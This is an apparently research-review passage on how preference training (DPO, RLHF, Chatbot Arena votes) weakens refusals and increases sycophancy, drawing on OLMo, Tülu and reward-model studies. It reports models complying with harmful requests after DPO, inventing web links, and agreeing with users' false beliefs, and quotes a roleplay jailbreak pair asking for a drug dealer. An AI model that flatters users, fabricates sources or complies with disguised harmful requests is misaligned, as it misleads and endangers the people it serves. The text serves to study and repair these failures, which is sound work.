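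These figures measure change from the SFT model, so they are consistent with the finding that SFT caused most of the decline in the older models, but they conflict with the smaller decline that Li and colleagues attribute to PPO and DPO. The newer models had better SFT data and different preference pairs, and they made one pass through the preference data instead of three. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, and preference training evidently does not always reduce truthfulness.

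The higher TruthfulQA scores do not simply reflect greater honesty. UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, and TuluDPO includes material from UltraFeedback, so training on either probably exposed the models to some of the test questions. Llama also gained 9.3 points on TruthfulQA from data that contained only code, while its score on a set of science questions fell from 55.0 to 45.1. It is unlikely to have learned new facts about the world from this data. Preference training can evidently change TruthfulQA scores for reasons unrelated to knowledge, which is also a reason for caution about the 25% fall in the older models.

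The newer comparison, by Djuhera and colleagues, leaves the safety question open. Its 14 benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following, but none measured refusals, stereotypes or privacy. A dataset could therefore have made all of these models more willing to help with dangerous requests without lowering their scores. Djuhera and colleagues also left their safety labels out of their selection method, because safety had shown no significant correlation with performance after training.

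## Lost refusals in the OLMo models, traced to their training examples

OLMo is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Developers often publish only the finished model, but Ai2 also publishes the preference pairs, the training recipes and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between training stages (Ai2, 2026). Its Tülu 3 models, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, are similarly open. Researchers can therefore measure refusals before and after DPO, search for the pairs behind any change, edit those pairs and train again. The influence study of Pythia and Llama-7B did not include editing and retraining.

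### Where the preference pairs come from

Ai2 trains these models in three stages. The first is SFT on data that includes refusals of harmful requests. The second is DPO on hundreds of thousands of preference pairs. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with a known answer.

The DPO preference pairs are general-purpose data with some safety examples mixed in, so a loss of refusals after DPO isn't necessarily a side effect of judging helpfulness alone. For OLMo 2, Ai2 collected answers to each prompt from several models in a pool of 20, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. Ai2 used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and picked the rejected response at random from the rest.

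OLMo 3 uses a newer dataset, Dolci, with 259,922 preference pairs. Some of them come from delta learning, which takes the chosen answer from a larger model and the rejected answer from a smaller one, without anyone comparing the two. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives an example using Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

Both methods can unintentionally produce pairs that favour harmful compliance. GPT-4o may score a refusal lower for not following the user's instructions. With delta learning, a pair rewards compliance whenever the smaller model refuses and the larger one complies.

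### How OLMo 2 lost some of its refusals

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B with the DPO version trained from it. They found a class of harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model often fulfilled. Each request came with an extra instruction about the answer's length, tone or format. Without that instruction, both models refused.

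One test prompt was a request for false information about a business competitor. When a word limit was added, the SFT model complied in none of 100 attempts and the DPO model complied in 95. A refusal test with only plain requests would not have shown the change.

Xiao and Aranguri first noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, and took 120 test prompts from it. Harmful compliance also jumped on a separate set of more naturally worded prompts, and it jumped by more in OLMo 2 32B.

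To find the pairs responsible, they used the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Activations for two answers to a prompt differ in ways that reflect the content of the answers, including whether one of them refuses. The method has four steps:

1. Collect prompts that isolate the change. Another model, Grok 4, wrote 8,000 harmful requests. The researchers kept the 150 for which only the DPO model gave a harmful answer, and only when the prompt included an extra instruction.
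2. Compute a behaviour vector. Run the SFT model on both models' answers to each of these prompts, and average its activations over each answer. Subtract the average for the SFT answer from the average for the DPO answer, then average the 150 differences. Call the result $b$.
3. Compute a datapoint vector for every training pair, by subtracting the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen answer. Call it $d$.
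4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

$$\cos(b, d) = \frac{b \cdot d}{\lVert b \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score means the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the DPO model's answers differ from the SFT model's.

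As a check, Xiao and Aranguri added the behaviour vector to the SFT model's activations while it was writing. Like the DPO model, the SFT model then began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they came with an extra instruction.

The highest-ranked pairs scored about 0.59. Their prompts were crude or explicit, often with detailed instructions about style, and in each case the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. One was a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the lowest-ranked pairs, which scored down to −0.63, the chosen answer refused. Some of those refusals were excessive, such as one declining to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The data therefore included examples favoring compliance and examples favoring refusal, and the ranking does not explain why the models came to refuse less.

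### Editing the pairs and training again

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the 378,000 in the dataset, and repeating DPO cut the harmful response rate by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78%. Swapping has a larger effect because the pairs then train the model to refuse rather than comply.

These results are much stronger evidence than the ranking alone because they show that changing the pairs changes the behaviour. They also suggest that the model generalized beyond the individual labels. A grader could reasonably prefer a poem mocking someone's looks to a refusal, since the poem is rude rather than dangerous. Yet removing pairs like this, along with many others, made the model less willing to write disinformation.

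Filtering left scores on school maths problems and instruction-following about the same, while swapping slightly lowered the maths score. Both edits slightly increased over-refusal on XSTest.

Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs in two other ways. One used GPT-5-mini to compare the toxicity of the two answers, and the other used gradients to estimate each pair's influence. When they removed 30,000 pairs, the activation method worked best. Once built, it cost about $30 to run, compared with $500 for GPT-5-mini and $320 for the gradient method. Both alternatives did better when they removed only a small number of pairs.

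The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that contained an answer from any of four source models. This figure needs some caution because each ranking method picked a different set of four, and 84% is the result for the most successful set. The edit also removes a lot of data, about 37% of all pairs if the 20 models contributed equally. The result shows that the source of an answer matters, but not that filtering by source is more precise than filtering by pair.

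### Predicting what Dolci would teach

Xiao and Aranguri started with a behaviour they wanted to explain. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues instead tried to predict from the preference pairs what DPO would change. They also work with Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result because its summary of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), advertises a product that will include the method.

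The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as religious scripture or the stock phrases of a refusal. Bhalla and colleagues ran the chosen and rejected answers through an SFT model and recorded which features were active in each. They grouped features that tend to occur together, and grouped pairs whose answers cover similar topics. For each topic, they calculated which features were more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. If refusal features are more common in the rejected answers, DPO should make refusals rarer.

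They tested the predictions on Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained on Dolci's SFT data, by comparing the features in its answers before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed (R² = 0.9).

That figure is high, but DPO is designed to make a model's answers resemble the chosen ones, and the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself. The predictions also concern features rather than how often a model will help with a crime. R² fell to 0.58 for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt. Predictions of such changes matter most for catching unexpected side effects, because ordinary testing can easily miss a change confined to rare prompts.

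One prediction was that DPO on Dolci would weaken refusals, because the chosen answers to many unsafe requests complied. Some of these requests were disguised as fiction. In an example from Goodfire, the user casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer for an illicit substance. The chosen answer plays along, while the rejected answer refuses.

### The loss of refusals and two repairs

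Bhalla and colleagues then measured refusals in four models. Three were trained on Dolci, and the fourth, Tülu 3 70B, on its own mixture of 337,000 pairs. The researchers also tried to prevent the loss of refusals by changing the DPO stage.

Both main repairs use a refusal score for each answer. The researchers compared the SFT model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing. An answer's score is how far its activations point in that direction at the word where the signal is strongest.

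The simpler repair is filtering. It drops the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's refusal score exceeds the chosen answer's by the most, which is about 13,000 pairs in Dolci. The other repair, reward shaping, keeps every pair but adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) + \lambda\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the same as in ordinary DPO. The refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers are $s_w$ and $s_l$, and λ is a negative number that sets the strength of the repair. If the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses, $s_w - s_l$ is negative and the added term is positive. The loss is then already low, so the model learns little from the pair. If the chosen answer is the refusal, the added term is negative and the model learns more. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen refusals more than training on the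 original data would, whereas filtering only removes examples that train the model to comply.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful response, averaged over several tests, and the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and type of request | SFT | Ordinary DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
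| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | 88.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, harmful | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, harmless | 89.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, harmful | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, harmless | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B, harmful | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B, harmless | 88.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 85.6 |

Ordinary DPO made every model more likely to give harmful responses, by anywhere from about 1 percentage point in OLMo 3 7B to 12 in Tülu 3 70B. The share of harmless requests that each model answered also rose, by 8 to 10 points, so the models became more willing to answer in general. Their average accuracy on 17 reasoning and maths tests rose by 3 to 12 points. A developer who checked only accuracy and over-refusal would have missed the increase in harmful responses.

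Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which gave the lowest rate of harmful responses in all four models, but three of the four then answered fewer harmless requests than they had after SFT. Filtering looks like the better compromise. In every model, it brought the rate of harmful responses below the SFT level (only slightly for Llama), and the model answered more harmless requests than after SFT. Accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary DPO.

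The researchers tried several strengths of each repair on the two smaller models and reported the best, so those results may somewhat overstate how well the repairs work. They tried only one strength each of filtering and reward shaping on the two larger models, and both repairs also worked there.

### Values that rose in SFT and fell in DPO

A study of the values expressed by OLMo 3 7B found a similar rise and fall in caution. Researchers gave each checkpoint 43,960 questions, each calling for a choice between two of 265 values. Another language model judged which value each answer favoured, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to rank the values from these judgements. Safety-related values, such as responsiveness to trauma, rose during SFT. During DPO, they fell, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded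 only answers that a program could check.

Much of the change in the model's values came from it refusing less often. On many questions, the answer that most strongly supports a safety-related value is a refusal, so a model that refuses less will automatically rank those values lower. When the researchers rewrote the questions to avoid refusals, the changes in values were still related to refusal, but less closely. DPO may therefore have made the model less cautious in ways that a count of refusals would miss.

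The researchers also ran DPO on 16,000 of OLMo's preference pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The swapped labels changed the model's values more than the original labels did, and shifted them towards safety. This is consistent with the strong effect of label swapping in OLMo 2, and suggests that reinforcing the caution a model learned in SFT is easier than reversing it.

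Another of their experiments comes closer to testing helpfulness-only data. DPO on the helpfulness half of HH lowered the safety-related values of the OLMo 3 SFT model, which had already learned to refuse. Surprisingly, DPO on the harmlessness half lowered them too. Many of the chosen answers in that half are harmful, and worse than anything the SFT model would have written. A correctly labelled pair can still make a model less safe if both answers are worse than the model's own.

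### Links that looked helpful

Dolci also taught the models the less familiar habit of giving web links when users ask for resources on sensitive topics, because the chosen answers to such requests often contained them. In one pair, the user wants help addressing the stigma of unemployment. The chosen answer lists academic articles with a link to each, while the rejected one describes government agencies and gives no links. The chosen answer looks better researched, but neither a rule based on model size nor a language model that only reads the text can show whether the links work.

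Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 such requests and had a program try every link in its answers. The number of failed links rose from 37 after SFT to 412 after DPO, mainly because the model produced far more links. Some real sites may reject automated visits, but the researchers inspected the links by hand and found that almost all were invented.

The fixes that worked for refusals did little here. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen answer only reduced the count to 354, and reward shaping left it between 399 and 429. The model may have learned the habit partly from pairs without links, since many of those pairs also reward answers that look detailed and authoritative.

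Other narrow habits were also hard to remove. After DPO, the model could name the benchmark behind a description 25% of the time, up from 8%, and filtering out the relevant pairs left the figure at 28%. The model also wrote more flattering replies to nonsensical physics questions. It became more likely to write comic fan fiction in which characters bathing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, and removing that cluster of pairs did not reduce this tendency either.

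### Why filtering works better for refusals

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested filtering on a wider range of behaviours and found that refusal was an unusual case. They used SFT rather than DPO, in a scaled-down version of OLMo 3's training with about 25,000 examples. For each of seven behaviours, they ranked the examples by apparent influence and retrained without the top 10% or 25%. They tried several ranking methods, including probes, gradients and a language model that read every example.

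For most behaviours, removing the examples ranked most influential worked no better than removing examples at random. One such behaviour was telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like that, yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say it less often. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce how often the model used bold text.

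Ranking did work in another of Rosser and Lee's experiments. They trained a model on 6,000 ordinary conversations and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, and 18.7% of its test answers showed emergent misalignment. The rate fell to zero after they removed the 6,000 examples that a language model ranked as most responsible for the misalignment. Removing 6,000 examples at random only reduced it to 13.9%.

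The researchers suggest that most of the other behaviours were already part of an assistant persona that the model had absorbed before SFT, and that almost any assistant data would bring it out. In support of this explanation, a model trained only on coding problems still picked up habits such as presenting both sides of an issue, but it did not learn to refuse. When the researchers added back the examples ranked as most relevant to refusal, refusals returned. Refusal therefore seems to depend unusually heavily on specific examples, which would help explain why editing a few per cent of the preference pairs worked so well in the DPO experiments.

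Refusals can also weaken when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked 40 training runs on harmless data, and refusals weakened in 22 of them. In those runs, a probe fitted to the original model had typically lost about half its signal after 200 training examples, before most of the rise in harmful compliance. OLMo may likewise have lost some refusals in DPO without any particular pair causing the loss. That could be one reason removing 30,000 pairs from OLMo 2's data left more than a third of the harmful behaviour in place.

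## How a reward that favours agreement makes a model more sycophantic

In the OLMo experiments, a small share of the preference pairs caused much of the loss of refusals. Sycophancy can instead come from a slight preference for answers that agree with the user, spread across many ordinary comparisons. Reward models learn this preference, and training against them can amplify it.

### What raters and reward models prefer

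Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, began by measuring sycophancy in five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the models often gave in. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. All five models had been trained partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference data.

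The researchers sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the rater's choice from a weighted sum of the features. It predicted the choice correctly on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

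Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, though not always the top one. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, all else equal. Raters also favoured truthful answers, which conflicts with rewarding agreement only when the user is wrong.

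Users are often right, so some of this preference for agreement may be harmless. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how strongly each answer in 18,060 HH comparisons endorsed the user's claim, and whether the claim was valid. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 14.7 for moral claims on which reasonable people disagree, but only 3.4 for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not simply teach flattery, but they point out that a model could still learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where the user was right.

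Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where the user was definitely wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. They scored the replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction to the endorsement, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

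These endorsements were unusually persuasive because, for each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The results therefore show how well very persuasive sycophantic answers can do, rather than how often ordinary ones are preferred.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, each on questions it got right when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured that answer on 24 to 63% of those questions. The model that led a major public ranking at the time did so on 31%.

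### From the reward to the model's behaviour

Shapira and colleagues work out what training against such a reward does to a model. Take a prompt $x$ in which the user holds a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. With tilt strength η (β in their paper), the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}/Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ equals the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the starting model's answers. The trained model's agreement rate is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,e^{\eta r}]/Z(x)$. Subtracting the starting model's rate, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]$, leaves a covariance:

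$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\; e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Since $Z(x)$ is always positive, the covariance alone determines whether agreement becomes more or less common.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time. Every agreeing answer scores 1.0, every correction scores 0.5, and η is 2. Training gives agreeing answers a weight of $e^{2}$, about 7.39, and corrections a weight of $e^{1}$, about 2.72. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 for agreement and 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90 for correction. Agreement makes up 2.22 of the 4.12 total, so the trained model agrees about 54% of the time.

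The increase in sycophancy also depends on how often the model agreed with users before training. When every answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, the covariance contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting model's agreement rate. This factor is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at either extreme. If the model in the example had agreed only 1% of the time before training, the same reward with η at 2 would have raised the rate to just under 3%. A model that already gives the correct answer with high probability, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

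For weak training, the condition becomes simpler. When η is small, $e^{\eta r}$ is close to $1 + \eta r$, so the change in the agreement rate is roughly

$$\eta\; p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ are the average rewards of the two groups of answers. Agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. In the example, with η at 0.1, the rise is 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.5, or about one percentage point.

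Under stronger training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average score. Suppose again that the model starts at 30% and that every agreeing answer scores 1, but that 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are excellent, score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and with η at 0.5 the agreement rate rises to 34%. With η at 2, the excellent corrections dominate and the rate falls to 7%. Stronger training can instead raise the agreement rate if a reward model generally favours corrections but gives a few charming endorsements very high scores. A short training run therefore may not show what a longer one would do.

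### From the comparisons to the reward

The gap in reward comes from the raters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that raters pick the agreeing answer over the correction 62% of the time, so the bias in the worked example is fairly mild. Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias on pairs that contain one agreeing answer, $y_1$, and one correction, $y_0$. They convert the probability that $y_1$ wins into log-odds and average over such pairs:

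$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, $B(x)$ equals the gap in average reward. A positive $B(x)$ then means that weak training will increase agreement with the false belief. The bias is towards whatever the user thinks, rather than towards one side of an issue, so collecting prompts from people on both sides would not remove it.

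$B(x)$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided results. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons, but $B(x)$ is about −0.09, and weak training would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

Real raters do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a reward model cannot reproduce all their choices. Shapira and colleagues show that a positive bias still produces a positive reward gap if it is large enough compared with the reward model's error. For instance, if all the win probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.5 is enough if the reward model's predictions are off by less than 4.5 percentage points on average. With larger errors, a positive bias may not produce a positive gap. In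 one of their examples, which has four possible answers, the raters favour agreement but the best-fitting reward model gives correction a higher reward.

### Who rates the answers

Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive or polite, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since the rater and the user are then the same person. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by strangers, but they have not tested this.

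The conjecture would apply to a lot of preference data. HH's crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages, and so did the people whose votes were used in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. But the crowdworkers in the misconception test had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and they still sometimes preferred replies that endorsed them. Using strangers as raters would probably reduce the bias but not remove it.

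Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the lead for agreeable answers was 10.6 points in HH but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values from annotators in five countries. They suggest that the difference is partly due to who the annotators were and what they were asked to do. But the datasets also contain different claims and answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of people rating answers to their own prompts. A cleaner test would have the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger rate the same pair of answers.

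Another proposal is to rely less on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI judges. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, whereas lists of prohibitions, such as those in a constitution, avoid the problem. The covariance result does not support Cheng's claim about preference data, since data that favour correction would make a model less sycophantic.

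AI judges can also favour sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that judged answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave it a positive weight.

### Tests in both directions

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and other sources. Some prompts tentatively suggested an answer, and others challenged a reply the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. In a typical example, a user who thought muscle could turn into fat without exercise asked whether this was true. One answer told the user they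 were basically right, and another said that muscle cannot turn into fat.

Three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply.

Part of this tilt may come from style. The instruction to support the user probably also made answers warmer and more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also don't involve a false belief. In one listed template the user suggests the correct answer, and one printed example asks for the model's favourite colour. The share of prompts on which the reward favours a factual error could therefore be lower than 30 to 40%.

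The next test increased the optimization pressure with best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N has a similar effect to a larger η, although the model itself does not change. In the worked example, every agreeing answer gets a higher reward than every correction, so the method selects an agreeing answer whenever the N answers include one. With N at 4, that happens 76% of the time.

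The researchers split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement, then applied best-of-N sampling to a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 model. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, sycophancy rose as N grew. On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, sycophancy fell, so optimizing for human preferences made the model more truthful on most of these questions.

This test is fairly easy for the theory to pass, because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the winning answers. It does show that a tilt measured on answers that a different model was instructed to write carries over to a model's ordinary answers. Shapira and colleagues also compared the SFT model with a public version trained further with PPO, and found the PPO version more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. Sycophancy can rise overall even when most prompts tilt towards correction,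 because the shifts on the other prompts can be larger. But they tested only one ready-made PPO model, so the comparison cannot show which part of its training caused the rise.

Claude 2's reward model also gave mixed results. Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As the number of answers grew, the chosen one became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes, and its feedback on a piece of writing depended more on whether the user liked it. The covariance depends on the starting model's answers as well as the reward, so the same reward model can make one model more sycophantic and another less. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement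 learning began, so pretraining and SFT must have contributed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test of actual training. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies rewarded for the values endorsed claims they should have challenged 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies rewarded for the opposites. The gap was only 0.3 points after 10 steps and grew steadily, as the theory predicts for a slight bias under increasing optimisation pressure. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

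### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing as little else as possible. On prompts with a false belief, it subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, A(x, y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\eta} \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. In the worked example, $m_1$ is $e^2$ and $m_0$ is $e^1$, so λ is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the agreeing answers' scores gives both groups a score of 0.5, so the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as it did at the start. If the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual.

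The researchers prove that this penalty is the smallest correction that keeps the model from agreeing with the false belief more often than the starting model did, where size is measured by KL divergence from the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. The penalty changes the total share of agreeing answers but leaves their probabilities relative to one another as RLHF set them, so the model still learns which agreeing answers are clearer or better written. Safe RLHF and other methods that set a limit on harm use a similar constraint.

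The correction only prevents an increase, so a model that was sycophantic before preference training stays sycophantic. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps the average agreement rate from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

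The main practical difficulty is detecting agreement. Developers need a program that can tell whether an answer endorses the user's belief, even if it does so only through omission or sympathetic framing. Training would then push the model towards any endorsement the program misses. Developers also have to know which beliefs are false, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

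Fein and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy from a reward model by finding and deleting the direction in its activations associated with agreeing with the user. This approach had worked for biases about length and expressing uncertainty. For sycophancy, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other loss.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, so their work doesn't show whether it would preserve the other benefits of RLHF. In the closest experiment, from the earlier paper *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a reward model's activations as input, to score how sycophantic an answer is. They subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems,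 with the user claiming to like or dislike each one, and used best-of-N to choose the replies.

As N grew, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion with the ordinary reward and less with the penalty. This shows that a detector can work well enough to reverse the effect, at least when the choice is among 32 answers or fewer. Papadatos and Freedman did not train a model against the corrected reward, which would have given it far more opportunity to exploit the probe's mistakes. They left for future work the question of how much the penalty lowers the quality of the answers.

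## User votes as a reward, in Chatbot Arena and in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The crowdworkers who labelled HH received written instructions to value honesty. Companies also collect judgements, through votes, thumbs-up buttons and emoji, from people who use chatbots for their own purposes and have no such instructions.

On Chatbot Arena, a popular public website, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers also train on them. The votes are general-purpose preference data, since visitors judge overall quality by their own standards and aren't asked to consider safety.

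### Votes against refusals

To find weaknesses in strong models, *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted Chatbot Arena's prompts into a tree of skills and ranked 64 models on each branch. On a branch about communication in sensitive contexts, two small open models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the prompts on that branch were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

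The researchers then ran OpenAI's moderation tool over the answers and kept the pairs in which it flagged only one answer as toxic. The other answer was often a refusal. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 50.89% of these pairs and the non-toxic one in only 28%, and the rest were ties. On the sensitive branch, the toxic answer won 86.84% of the time and the non-toxic one less than 3%. The published percentages for this branch match 33 toxic wins out of 38 pairs, or 37 with ties included, so the sample may be very small.

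The tool can flag a crude joke as well as a threat, so an answer it marks as toxic is not necessarily dangerous. It is also known to miss a lot of toxic text. These figures therefore show that voters often prefer offensive answers to clean ones, but they don't measure how often voters reward help with a crime.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, reached a similar result without looking for toxicity in advance. They removed questions with objectively correct answers and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each pair. They then had GPT-5 describe each resulting feature in words, and used a regression that controlled for length to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning.

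In Arena, refusing the request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering the win rate by 31 percentage points. That figure is the gap between an answer's win rate when it refuses and its win rate when the other answer refuses, so it corresponds to a refusal winning roughly 35% of the time. In Zeng and colleagues' counts, the non-toxic answer wins almost the same share of pairs, excluding ties. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values of this feature, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an unsafe answer.

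Voters also disliked answers that avoided sexual descriptions, by 14 points. The effect was the same after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals cannot fully explain the preference for sexual descriptions.

The same analysis found the opposite preference in HH, where answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. Much of this difference could come from the red-teaming half of HH, where the chosen reply is the less harmful one.

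Training on Arena's votes turns the preference into a reward. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the votes, using Llama 3.2 3B, and it scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Like Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward models, it scored below chance because it applied a relevant distinction backwards. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. The safety score rose to 46.2%, and scores for other abilities, such as maths and instruction-following, did not change measurably. They did not train a chat model on either version of the data, though they cite earlier work in which RLHF on Arena data had made models less safe.

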